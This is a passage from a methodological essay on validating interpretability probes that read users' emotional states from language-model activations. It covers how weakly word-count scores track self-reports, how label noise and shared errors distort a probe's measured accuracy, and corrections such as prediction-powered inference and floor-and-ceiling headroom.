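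In the recordings, several emotion-word scores correlated with the speakers' feelings, and the significant correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.25 in size. In the typed text, the significant correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.10, and none involved an emotion-word score. People who felt worse than usual typed more and, in some cases, used "I" more often. Speaking and typing differ in other ways, and the team had to use an automatic translation of LIWC. But the typed text was longer, which should have helped, and its scores still followed feelings less closely. The traveller's question about turbulence is more like the typed text because it asks for advice rather than describing a feeling.

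Everyday speech gave the weakest result. *The Language of Well-Being* (Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested whether students felt more emotion than usual when they used more emotion words than usual. The students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and four times a day they reported their emotions over the past hour. The researchers matched each report with the speech from the three hours around it, an average of 177 words, which gave 1,579 observations from 185 people. The standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations, were between −0.03 and 0.04 for all five lists of emotion words, and the confidence intervals largely exclude values above 0.10.

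A list of words about social life did better than any emotion list, with a coefficient of 0.10 for positive emotion. One likely reason is that people tend to be happier in company and talk about the people they are with. Such an indirect sign can be useful, but it reflects what someone is doing, so it would mislead if they were miserable at a party.

The r₂ of a word list is therefore realistically between zero and 0.2 for one chat message about something other than the user's feelings.

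### From single moments to persons and groups

A score can fail to track someone's mood from hour to hour and still identify people who are anxious in general. Sun and colleagues note that people's word use is moderately stable over time and correlates with personality, age and mental health. They also summarise earlier comparisons between people. Among 201 Facebook users, those who used more negative-emotion words reported more anxiety, depression and stress, but use of positive-emotion words was unrelated to all three. A meta-analysis of more than 4,300 people who completed laboratory language tasks also found that those with more symptoms of depression used more negative-emotion words, but a study of 96 people's everyday speech found no such relationship.

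Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis between persons, with 248 people and about 2,500 words from each. Correlations between emotion-word scores and average reported emotion ranged from −0.12 to 0.07, and none was statistically significant. Carlier and colleagues also found no significant correlations between persons, but they had fewer than 60 people, so a correlation would have needed to be above roughly 0.26 to be significant even before they corrected for the number of tests.

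The best-known marker of depression is frequent use of first-person pronouns such as "I". Researchers have repeatedly found this link, but Carlier and colleagues describe the correlation as small. It also depends on the setting. In the students' everyday speech, the use of "I" had a correlation of −0.01 with average negative emotion.

Text scores that correlate with what people report feeling may still add nothing to what other features of the text provide. Yeh and colleagues tested this for depression in the July 2026 study that shuffled LIWC profiles among participants. They used five collections of interviews and speech tasks, two in English and three in Chinese, with 52 to 275 participants each. The depression labels came from questionnaires, clinical rating scales or diagnoses. The team measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives depressed and non-depressed participants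 equal weight. Adding LIWC to a set of speech and text features raised macro-F1 by 0.002, and adding it to a set of speech features alone lowered it by 0.008. Real LIWC profiles scored 0.008 higher than shuffled ones with the first set and 0.001 lower with the second. When the team instead shuffled the text embeddings, a language model's numerical summaries of each transcript, the gap between real and shuffled was 0.082.

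The study had little power to detect small gains. With only five collections, the smallest p-value its main test could produce was 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Yeh and colleagues warn against concluding that LIWC contains no information about depression, because the other features might already contain the same information, or it might be too weak to help. They tried to predict the LIWC scores from the other features and mostly failed, which counts a little against the first explanation, although such predictions are hard with so few participants.

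Weak scores are more useful for comparing large groups than individuals. Suppose one person is a standard deviation more anxious than another, and each writes a short text whose score correlates with anxiety at 0.18. On average their scores differ by 0.18 standard deviations, but the random part of that difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If anxiety and scores follow a bell curve, the more anxious person gets the higher score only 55% of the time. For two groups of 1,000 people whose average anxiety differs by the same amount, the expected difference is still 0.18, but the standard deviation of the random part shrinks to about 0.04, so the more anxious group will almost certainly have the higher average score.

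A larger sample reduces only the errors that differ from text to text, so it can still produce a precise but wrong answer. If one group writes about flight safety and the other about holiday hotels, the first will use more words expressing fear however many messages the researcher collects. Kross and colleagues ran simulations with increasing numbers of Facebook observations. The link between emotion words and reported feelings became statistically significant, but in three of their six models it ran opposite to the direction theory predicts.

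Group results are also weak evidence about individuals. Sun and colleagues describe a study that predicted the life satisfaction of US counties from the topics of local tweets, even though the people who tweeted weren't the people surveyed. A researcher could use that method to compare counties, but not to label one user's message.

### How repeatable are a language model's ratings?

The human judges' success on Facebook posts suggests that a rater who understands whole sentences could do better than a word list. A language model might be such a rater, but its answers can vary when it scores the same text twice. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, measured this variation on 15 calls to a Polish call centre. They divided the calls into 552 segments of about six seconds each and gave the recordings and transcripts to three models: GPT-4o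 audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model rated every segment four times on 213 metrics, including measures of emotion, engagement and style of thinking.

The researchers measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It compares the differences between segments with the differences between repeated ratings of one segment. For a single rating the formula is

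ICC(3,1) = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) × MS_W),

and for the average of k ratings it is

ICC(3,k) = (MS_B − MS_W) / MS_B.

MS_B measures how much the segments differ from one another, and MS_W measures how much the ratings of the same segment differ. If repeated ratings are identical, MS_W is zero and both coefficients equal 1. Suppose MS_B is 10, MS_W is 1 and the model rates each segment four times. A single rating then has an ICC of 9/13, or 0.69, while the average of four has an ICC of 9/10, or 0.90. Averaging moves the same metric from the researchers' "moderate" category to their "excellent" category, which starts at 0.9.

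| Metrics with an ICC of at least 0.9 | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 213 metrics, single rating | 88 | 46 | 126 |
| All 213 metrics, average of four | 159 | 98 | 156 |
| 64 emotion metrics, single rating | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 64 emotion metrics, average of four | 28 | 22 | 23 |

Only 31 of the 213 metrics reached 0.9 on a single rating in all three models, and averaging raised the number to 89. Krzemińska and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't adapt to a user based on one unstable rating, but that researchers can still use such metrics to look for patterns across many conversations.

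The figure of 31 somewhat understates how useful the models are for scoring text. A researcher who uses one model doesn't need a metric to be stable in three. Some of the emotion metrics required the models to estimate properties of the sound, such as pitch range, which ordinary audio software can measure directly. The ICC is also low when the segments hardly differ, so a metric could fail because nearly all the callers were equally calm. Straightforward judgements were much more consistent than the totals suggest. Ratings of how negative or positive the speaker sounded had single-rating ICCs of 0.88 to 0.93. The ICCs for ratings of how far the speaker's arousal had shifted were between −0.05 and 0.17, so those ratings were almost entirely noise.

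All three models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But Gemini 2.5 had nearly three times as many excellent metrics overall as Gemini 2.0 and only one more among the emotion metrics, so improvement on other metrics doesn't guarantee stable ratings of emotion.

Repeatable ratings aren't necessarily accurate. Only 9 of the 31 stable metrics had nearly identical values in every pair of models, so two models can each be consistent and still give different ratings. Averaging can't correct an error that a model makes every time, such as mistaking politeness for calm. The researchers chose not to compare the ratings with what callers said they felt, because they don't regard people as a stable reference for such judgements. Their results therefore can't show whether a language model's r₂ is higher than LIWC's.

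### Text length, norms and the limits of self-report

Word counting works in some settings. *The words of our inner worlds* analysed people's reports of their dreams and of moments when their minds wandered. LIWC emotion scores followed the writers' ratings of how positive or negative each episode felt, both within and between persons. The writers gave only overall ratings, so the result doesn't show that LIWC can separate anxiety from sadness, but it fits with the results from the pandemic texts and the Dutch voice messages, in which people were also describing their own experience.

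The advice to use more text needs the same qualification, because more words help when they are about how someone feels. The formula fitted to the pandemic texts predicts a correlation of about 0.5 for a text of 2,500 words. Sun and colleagues recorded about that many words of everyday speech from each student, but the correlation between the students' anxiety words and their average negative emotion was 0.04. Pooling a user's last ten requests for help with a spreadsheet may likewise add very little.

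Norms from the right setting couldn't have raised the correlations in these studies. Each study compared texts from one setting, and norming them all against the same population doesn't change a correlation. Comparing people with their own usual level is more promising, because some people always use more emotional language than others. The Dutch study and the study of everyday speech both did this, but their results for typed text and everyday speech were still close to zero.

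A better objection is that the reports are imperfect. Carlier and colleagues note that frequent surveys are a burden, bored participants give superficial answers, people may want to look good, and thinking about an emotion can change it. Their participants recorded a voice message after only 19% of surveys, and the rate fell as the study went on. The Psychologist, in a digest of the everyday speech study, adds that word use might reflect some part of emotion that questionnaires miss, perhaps because people aren't aware of it. If so, a correlation would be low partly because text scores and questionnaires measure different things.

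Kleinberg and colleagues still prefer self-reports to labels from outside readers, because the aim is to learn what the author felt. Random error in the reports can't explain much of the gap either. In the everyday speech study, the measure of positive emotion had a reliability of 0.84 for changes within a person. Correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.18 only to 0.20 and one of 0.33 to 0.36, and would leave a correlation of zero unchanged. On Facebook, the reports were reliable enough for human judges to predict them from the same posts, although counts of emotion words had failed to.

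## What errors in the labels do to a probe's measured accuracy

Random error in people's reports mattered little because the reports were fairly reliable. Text scores contain much larger errors, which affect any test that uses the scores as labels. These errors make a good probe look poor if its own errors are unrelated to them, but a probe that makes the same errors as the scores can look excellent even if it is poor.

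### Unrelated errors hide a good probe

Suppose a text score correlates with users' real anxiety at 0.32, about as well as LIWC's anxiety list did on the long pandemic texts. Suppose also that a probe correlates with the same anxiety at 0.80, which would be impressive. How strongly will the probe correlate with the score?

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the relevant formula in 1904, and Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, restate it for modern biological data. Each measurement is a true value plus a random error, x = x₀ + εₓ and y = y₀ + ε_y, and the two errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. The errors add to the spread of x and y without adding anything that x and y have in common, so the correlation shrinks:

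r(x, y) = A × r(x₀, y₀), where A = 1 / √[(1 + var(εₓ)/var(x₀)) × (1 + var(ε_y)/var(y₀))].

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. The probe P and the score S both measure the same true value, the user's state U, so r(x₀, y₀) is 1 and A is the whole answer. The state accounts for 0.80² = 64% of the probe's variance and 0.32² = 10% of the score's. Putting these shares into the formula gives

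r(P, S) = r(P, U) × r(S, U) = 0.80 × 0.32 = 0.256.

Even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only 0.32. Saccenti and colleagues mention that metabolism researchers usually count two substances as related only if they correlate above 0.6, a threshold that would reject a perfect probe here.

Collecting more users makes the measured correlation more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.80. With 100 users, a 95% confidence interval around 0.256 runs from about 0.06 to 0.43, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion. With several thousand users, the researcher could reliably tell this probe from one that correlates with anxiety at only 0.40, because the weaker probe would correlate with the score at 0.13. So a researcher can still use a poor score to rank probes correctly, as long as the score's errors are unrelated to the probes' errors.

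The same thing happens with yes/no labels. Let a be the probe's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. The probe agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 30% of the test labels are wrong, a probe that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.66. In general, if a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the probe's lead over the 50% expected from guessing is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so here it falls from 40 points to 16.

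An error rate of 30% is low for a score this weak. If anxiety, the score and the probe's output all follow bell curves and the researcher splits each at its median, a score that correlates with anxiety at 0.32 mislabels about 40% of users. The probe from the first example would still classify 80% of users correctly but would match only 58% of the labels, while a perfect probe would match 60%.

Labels often err more in one direction than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes these errors using sensitivity (the share of true cases the labeller catches) and specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly leaves out). In one of its examples, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. If 10% of users are anxious, a labeller with these rates marks 36% of users as anxious, 9% correctly and 27% wrongly. Of that 36%, a perfect probe would flag only the 9%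 who are anxious, so judged against the labels it would appear to miss three-quarters of the anxious users.

### Noise in training labels and noise in test labels

All these figures concern errors in the labels used to test a probe, which change its measured accuracy but not the probe itself. Errors in the training labels do change the probe, although random errors often reduce its accuracy surprisingly little.

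The simple probe that subtracts one average from another shows why. Let μ₁ be the average activations over truly anxious texts and μ₀ the average over calm ones, with equal numbers of each. If a random share e of the labels is flipped, the group labelled anxious has the average (1 − e)μ₁ + eμ₀, and the group labelled calm has (1 − e)μ₀ + eμ₁. The difference between them is

(1 − 2e)(μ₁ − μ₀).

With 30% of labels flipped, the direction is the same as before but 40% as long, so the researcher needs about six times as many texts (1/0.4²) to estimate it equally well. With enough texts, the probe can be far more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

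Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) flipped 5%, 10% and 15% of the training labels for linear probes and found only a slight drop in the correlation it used for evaluation. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested higher rates on a small language model that sorts messages, for instance by the department that should handle them. They retrained the whole model instead of fitting a probe, and they kept the 1,065 test labels clean.

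| Wrong training labels | Change in accuracy, from 86.9% |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, always the most confusable wrong answer | −7.4 points |

Each row reports a single training run, and the 10% result is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. For comparison, random errors in 20% of the test labels would have lowered the original model's measured accuracy to about 70% without making the model any worse.

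The last row matters most for text scores. Wrong labels that followed a pattern did more than twice as much damage as the same number of random ones, though the gap may be somewhat overstated because Khan and Misri used the test items to find out which answers were confusable. LIWC's mistakes also follow patterns. If it gives high anxiety scores to calm people who write about turbulence, the difference between the two averages will point partly towards turbulence, and adding more texts will make the estimate of that direction more precise without correcting it.

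Researchers also use labels to choose between probes, for example to decide which layer to read. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) trained probes on 113 datasets with up to half of the training labels flipped. It normally picked the best method on a validation set, but here it compared two methods fixed in advance because the validation labels were corrupted too. Choosing a layer by its agreement with LIWC carries a similar risk, because it may favor the layer that best encodes word counts.

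The same study also found errors in the original labels of CoLA, a well-known set of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that when their probe classified a sentence as ungrammatical and the label disagreed, the sentence often did look ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. A probe trained on the original labels matched the vote about as often as those labels did. The vote is also imperfect, since an earlier check with native speakers found only 13% disagreement with the labels. Still, the case is a good reason to read the messages on which a probe and its labels disagree before counting every disagreement as the probe's error.

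### Shared errors make a bad probe look good

All the results on attenuation depend on the probe and the score making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely because both work from the same message. Without that assumption, the correlation between probe and score only sets limits on how well the probe tracks the user's state. The formula in the first section gave those limits without proof.

The proof is short. Rescale P, S and U so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and write a for r(P, S) and b for r(S, U). Then split the probe and the state into a part that the score predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score:

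P = aS + √(1 − a²) × E₁

U = bS + √(1 − b²) × E₂

Multiplying the two lines and averaging over users gives

r(P, U) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × c,

where c is the correlation between the two remainders. Comparing the probe with the score reveals nothing about c, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Those two values give the lower and upper limits.

A LessWrong post, *when is correlation transitive*, proves the same result and shows that both limits can occur. For a score that correlates with the state at 0.32, the limits are as follows.

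| Probe and score | Probe and real state: lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | −0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | −0.57 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | −0.13 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A probe that correlates with the score at 0.90 can't correlate with real anxiety above 0.70, and that correlation could even be slightly negative, though 0.90 would count as an excellent result in most papers. As agreement with the score rises past 0.90, the maximum falls further, until a probe that reproduces the score exactly measures anxiety only as well as the score does.

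Only 10% of the score's variance comes from the user's anxiety. The other 90% comes from topic, style, message length and chance, and a probe can agree with the score by matching that part. In the extreme case, a probe that captures all of the 90% and none of the 10% has a correlation of √0.90, or about 0.95, with the score and zero with anxiety. A probe that measures anxiety perfectly has a correlation of only √0.10, or about 0.32, with the score, so it would rank far below the first probe if the two were judged by agreement with the score.

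The limits describe worst cases. The LessWrong post also shows that if nothing else is known about three quantities, and all arrangements are equally likely, the expected value of r(P, U) is the product ab. For an agreement of 0.90, that is 0.29. Agreement is therefore some evidence in the probe's favour, but 0.29 is a poor result, well below the 0.80 of the probe that agreed with the score at only 0.256. The estimate also assumes that nothing else is known, whereas here we know that the probe and the score both depend on the same text. Readers point out in the comments under the post that knowledge of what causes the correlations should replace the product estimate.

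If 30% of yes/no labels are wrong and a probe makes exactly the same mistakes, its observed accuracy is 100% but its true accuracy is 70%. If the probe instead agrees with 90% of these labels, its true accuracy is between 60% and 80%.

If a probe's errors are unrelated to the score's errors, the probe can't correlate with the score more strongly than the user's state does, or match more than a share 1 − e of the labels. So if a probe's agreement with a score is 0.90 and the score's validity is 0.32, the two must share something other than the user's state. Agreement below the limit doesn't rule this out, because a weak probe can share some of the score's errors and still stay below it.

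### Corrections that still need independent errors

Spearman's formula can also be used to recover the true correlation, by dividing the observed one by A. Psychologists often divide by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities instead. For text scores this corrects too little, because reliability reflects only errors that vary from one measurement to the next, and a word list that scores somebody's favourite expression wrongly will do so every time. If the score has a reliability of 0.80 across several messages that a person writes in the same mood, correcting the observed correlation of 0.256 for it gives 0.256/√0.80 = 0.29, which is still far below the true correlation of 0.80.

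Recovering the 0.80 requires dividing by 0.32, the score's correlation with the real state, which we can learn only from a study that measures real states. The 0.32 comes from pandemic essays and may not hold for chat messages. If the score's correlation with anxiety in chat were 0.40, the correct result would be 0.64 instead of 0.80.

Shared errors make the correction misleading. If a probe correlates with anxiety at only 0.40 but shares enough errors with the score to correlate with the score at 0.30, the correction gives 0.30/0.32 = 0.94 instead of 0.40. Corrected values sometimes exceed 1, which is an obvious sign of trouble, although Saccenti and colleagues note that sampling error alone can cause it. They also give a formula for shared errors that subtracts a term for the size of the shared part, but the probe and the score alone aren't enough to work out that size.

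Correcting for the error rate of yes/no labels has the same weakness. Solving the earlier formula for the probe's accuracy gives a = (observed − e)/(1 − 2e). With an observed accuracy of 0.66, an assumed error rate of 30% gives 0.90, but 25% gives 0.82 and 35% gives an impossible 1.03. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled calibration set and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in its confidence intervals. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a labeller's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of text, which would help if LIWC were worse on messages about flying and the researcher knew it. But using such rates to correct a probe's accuracy assumes that the labeller errs equally often where the probe is right and where it is wrong, which is false when the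 probe and the labeller share errors.

Another approach is to use several measures and treat the state as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that explains why the measures correlate. Three measures are enough if their errors are independent. Say the third one, T, correlates with anxiety at 0.60. Then the probe and T correlate at 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, and the score and T at 0.32 × 0.60 = 0.192. The researcher sees only the three correlations between measures, and can compute

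r(P, U)² = r(P, S) × r(P, T) / r(S, T) = 0.256 × 0.48 / 0.192 = 0.64,

which gives the correct 0.80 without a single observation of anyone's real state. But if shared wording raises r(P, S) from 0.256 to 0.36, the same calculation gives 0.95.

Three correlations aren't enough to show whether the model is wrong, because it has three unknowns and will usually fit the correlations exactly. A fourth measure allows a check, since every set of three should give the same answer. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) tried this with four classifiers. The classifiers' errors were only weakly correlated when the sets of three gave consistent answers, and strongly correlated when the answers conflicted. The check fails if all four measures respond only to frightened vocabulary, because they will fit a single hidden variable very well even though that variable is vocabulary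 rather than fear.

Adding more raters of the same kind helps less when their errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models this for a jury of language models. By its formula, if five raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 72% of the time when the correlation is 0.5.

Adjusting all the scores to remove a suspected shared error, such as an effect of message length, can also remove real signal. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this kind of adjustment makes results worse when the suspected bias partly reflects a real difference. On a set of summaries that people had rated, longer summaries really were better, and adjusting for length reduced the method's success at finding the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. In the Dutch keyboard study, people who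 felt worse typed more, so adjusting for length would remove some of the signal about how they felt.

### Combining many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

A more robust approach is to ask a small random sample of users how they feel and use their answers to measure the text score's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. Applied to a probe's accuracy, it computes

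accuracy = F_all + (Y_sample − F_sample).

F_all is the probe's agreement with the text score over all messages, and F_sample is the same agreement within the sample. Y_sample is the probe's agreement with the users' own reports. The term in brackets corrects for errors in the text score.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 messages and asks 400 of the writers how anxious they are. The probe agrees with the psycholinguistic score on 90% of all messages and 88% of the sampled ones, but with only 61% of the writers' reports. The probe's estimated agreement with self-reports across all the messages is then 0.90 + (0.61 − 0.88) = 0.63. Errors shared by the probe and the score don't bias this estimate, because the sample measures how much they inflate the agreement. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the scores are. The basic version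 of the method requires that the sample come from the same population as the other messages and that the scores were not fitted to the sample.

A bad score can't save much work. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method that multiplies the cheap labels' contribution by a weight λ. A λ of 0 ignores the cheap labels, a λ of 1 gives the original method, and any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of cheap labels, the variance of an estimated average falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the cheap and trusted values. For users' average anxiety and a score with r = 0.32, the variance falls by 10%, so 400 reports with the score give as precise an estimate as about 446 without it. At r = 0.13, the rough guess for a 13-word chat message, the variance falls by less than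 2%.

The saving can even be negative, because the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same few reports. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data and n trusted labels, the cheap labels help only if the correlation r exceeds 1/√(n − 2). A correlation of 0.32 therefore requires at least 12 reports, and one of 0.13 requires at least 62. Estimating the weight on one half of the reports and applying it to the other half requires about twice as many, but it is safer, because using the same reports for both steps can make the confidence intervals too narrow.

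Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced for social scientists, extends the idea to regressions. A researcher could use it to estimate how users' real anxiety rises with the probe's output. The method first fits a model g that predicts the trusted label from the cheap one and anything else available, then gives every message the value

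Ỹ = g + (R/π) × (Y − g).

R is 1 if the user was asked and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of being asked. If π is 0.04, g is 0.3 and a user who was asked reports being anxious (Y = 1), then Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g) = 0.3 + 25 × 0.7 = 17.8. This value makes no sense as a score for one person, but each person asked represents 25 people, so the errors of g cancel on average, even if g is badly wrong.

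Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, a language model had assigned one of six emotions to each of 498 texts, with 70% accuracy, and the task was to estimate how common each emotion was. They treated the benchmark's own labels as correct.

| Labels used | Average bias, points | 95% intervals containing the truth | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 2.0 | 67% | 2.9 |
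| 100 trusted labels only | 0.1 | 94% | 3.7 |
| Both, combined | 0.1 | 94% | 3.2 |

Adding the language model's labels reduced the typical error about as much as increasing the number of trusted labels by a third would have. Using the language model's labels alone gave the smallest typical error, but the resulting intervals excluded the true value a third of the time, so a researcher would have been far too confident in them. On a toxicity dataset, where the language model was only 57% accurate, adding its labels reduced the error from 5.0 points to 4.9.

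The method mainly assumes that the researcher knows each user's chance of being asked and that nobody's chance is zero. The chances don't have to be equal, so the researcher could ask a larger share of the users on whom the probe and the score disagree. Refusals are a bigger problem, and they were common in the Dutch study. If the most anxious users are the least likely to answer, the researcher no longer knows each user's chance of ending up in the sample.

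The trusted labels also have to be accurate, since both methods treat them as the truth. Random error in the reports would again attenuate the measured correlation, though less severely. If the reports had a reliability of 0.84, as in the study of everyday speech, a probe that correlates with the real state at 0.80 would appear to correlate at 0.73.

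## When agreement comes only from shared wording

Even if every user reports their anxiety accurately and a probe predicts those reports well, the model may not represent these users as anxious. Its activations may simply preserve words such as "nervous", which the probe then picks up. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) ask whether a chatbot has a world model of its user or only a "word model". Their example is a probe that predicts a wealthy user from "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe may be detecting a representation of the user as wealthy, or just the name of an expensive car.

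Text scores make this problem worse, because the score and the activations come from the same message. To judge a probe's agreement with a score, we need to know how well the words alone predict that score.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes comparing every probe result with two reference points. Let T be the target that the probe predicts, I the full text that the model received, and O a simpler description of that text, such as its word counts. The floor is the share of T's variance that the best possible prediction from O explains, and the ceiling is the share that the best possible prediction from I explains:

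floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target among texts with the same O, and E averages it over all texts. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. If the probe's R² is the share of variance it explains on new texts, the fraction of the headroom it recovers is

U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and a U of 1 means it recovers everything that can be learned from the text. In theory, no probe can exceed the ceiling, because the model computes its activations from the text.

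One of Garg's examples is scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. A probe on it recovered similar shares of the headroom between floor and ceiling on two datasets, even though its R² was 0.81 on the first and 0.57 on the second. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and both ceilings were 0.97, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

The result also depends on what O includes. For the Othello model described earlier, Garg's linear probe for black and white stones was 74% accurate. A classifier given only the move number and the square's position reached 62%, so the probe closed about a third of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. A classifier also given who had placed a stone on each square, and when, reached 80%. It did so without computing which stones had since changed colour, which is the computation the probe was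 supposed to reveal. The linear probe for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% against a baseline of 81%, so it does show that the model tracks the colour changes.

Headroom disappears if the simple features already determine the target, or if the rest of the text adds almost nothing about it. The first problem raises the floor to the ceiling, and the second lowers the ceiling to the floor. User-model probes can run into either one.

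### The dashboard probes against a word classifier

Garg applied the method to the dashboard probes, which Chen and colleagues had trained on role-played conversations. The floor came from a classifier that did not use a language model. It used single words, pairs of words and runs of two to four characters, weighted by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to those that occur in most conversations. Garg used accuracy instead of R² because the targets are categories.

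| Attribute | Guessing the commonest group | Wording alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the interval for wording alone, and every control probe scores below the word classifier. The classifier does about as well when given only the user's messages (0.91 to 0.98), so the clues are in what the simulated users wrote, not in the chatbot's replies.

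U isn't much help here because little headroom remains. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which leaves a headroom of 0.08 for gender and 0.02 for age. The reading probes have a U of 0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education, although their accuracy differs from the word classifier's by only two points for gender and one point for education. Garg recommends comparing the accuracies directly.

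Word classifiers scored lower when the conversations used for training and testing came from different sources. A classifier trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested on conversations by Llama-2-Chat scored 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The released data include no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education. Garg concludes that the classifier partly learned one model's writing style rather than the attribute itself. That explanation fits age and socioeconomic status, where classifiers trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations scored 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, such a classifier scored only 0.77, so changing the source barely lowered the score. The wording of the Llama-2-Chat conversations may reveal less about gender, or there may have been too few conversations to learn from.

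Garg doesn't report probe accuracies for this split, though they would be more informative than the original ones. If a gender probe stayed at 0.94 while the word classifier fell to 0.76, the probe would be using information in the activations that the classifier couldn't learn from the words. Probes for whether a statement is true have passed a similar test. After training on statements that compare numbers, they classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, while a word classifier scored 49%, about chance.

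Garg cautions that the re-analysis doesn't show that the model lacks a user model. The simulated users were supposed to reveal their attributes, so a high floor was inevitable. The published accuracies can't show whether a user model exists. Chen and colleagues' steering results are separate evidence, because they depend on how the chatbot's answers change, not on probe accuracy.

Real conversations may have the opposite problem of revealing too little about users. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used Kimi K2.6, a frontier reasoning model, to infer the demographics of real users from their conversations. The model did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. For the other attributes, even the best achievable accuracy may be close to that baseline, although a better method might find more.

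### Why a dictionary score leaves no headroom

Garg's definitions have a consequence for text scores used as labels, though Garg doesn't discuss this use. Let the target be a dictionary score S, the percentage of a message's words that are on a list, and let O record how often each word occurs in the message.

Two messages with the same word counts always have the same score, so no variance remains once O is known. Var(S | O) is 0, and therefore

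floor = 1 − 0 / Var(S) = 1.

The ceiling can't be lower than the floor or higher than 1, so it is also 1. The headroom is zero, and U is undefined because its denominator is zero.

Even close agreement between a probe and a dictionary score, then, can't show that the model computes anything about the user beyond the words in the message. A probe with an R² of 1 only matches what counting words would give. An R² of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variance in the score unexplained, and the comparison can't show whether that 15% comes from error or from a correct inference, such as the one about the flyer who kept checking the forecast. This holds even if the researcher trained the probe on other labels and used LIWC only to test it, because word counts could still produce all of the agreement.

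The same derivation applies to z-scores with fixed norms and to averages of word ratings, since both can be computed from the word counts. It also applies to readability formulas if O includes punctuation marks, which determine the number of sentences.

A researcher who estimates the floor with an ordinary word classifier may get a value below 1, because the classifier learns the word list from examples and will miss words that never appear in its training texts. A probe can do better because language models tend to have similar activations for words with similar meanings. For example, a probe trained on texts containing "nervous" and "scared" may also respond to "jittery". The probe would then seem to recover some headroom, but this would only show that the model represents these words similarly. The researcher can avoid this mistake by computing the floor with the dictionary itself, which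 gives exactly 1.

Comparing a probe with a dictionary score can still catch obvious failures. If an anxiety probe doesn't respond at all when people describe their own feelings with words such as "terrified", the probe is probably faulty.

### Classifiers, language-model raters and self-reports as labels

With other labels there can be some headroom, but it means something different in each case.

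| Label | Floor from word counts | Ceiling | What the headroom contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary score | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Emotion classifier | Below 1, often high | 1 | The classifier's use of word order and context, including its mistakes |
| Language-model rater | Below 1 | Limited by the rater's repeatability | The rater's interpretation, including its mistakes |
| Self-report | Low | Unknown, well below 1 | Information about the writer's feelings that word counts miss |

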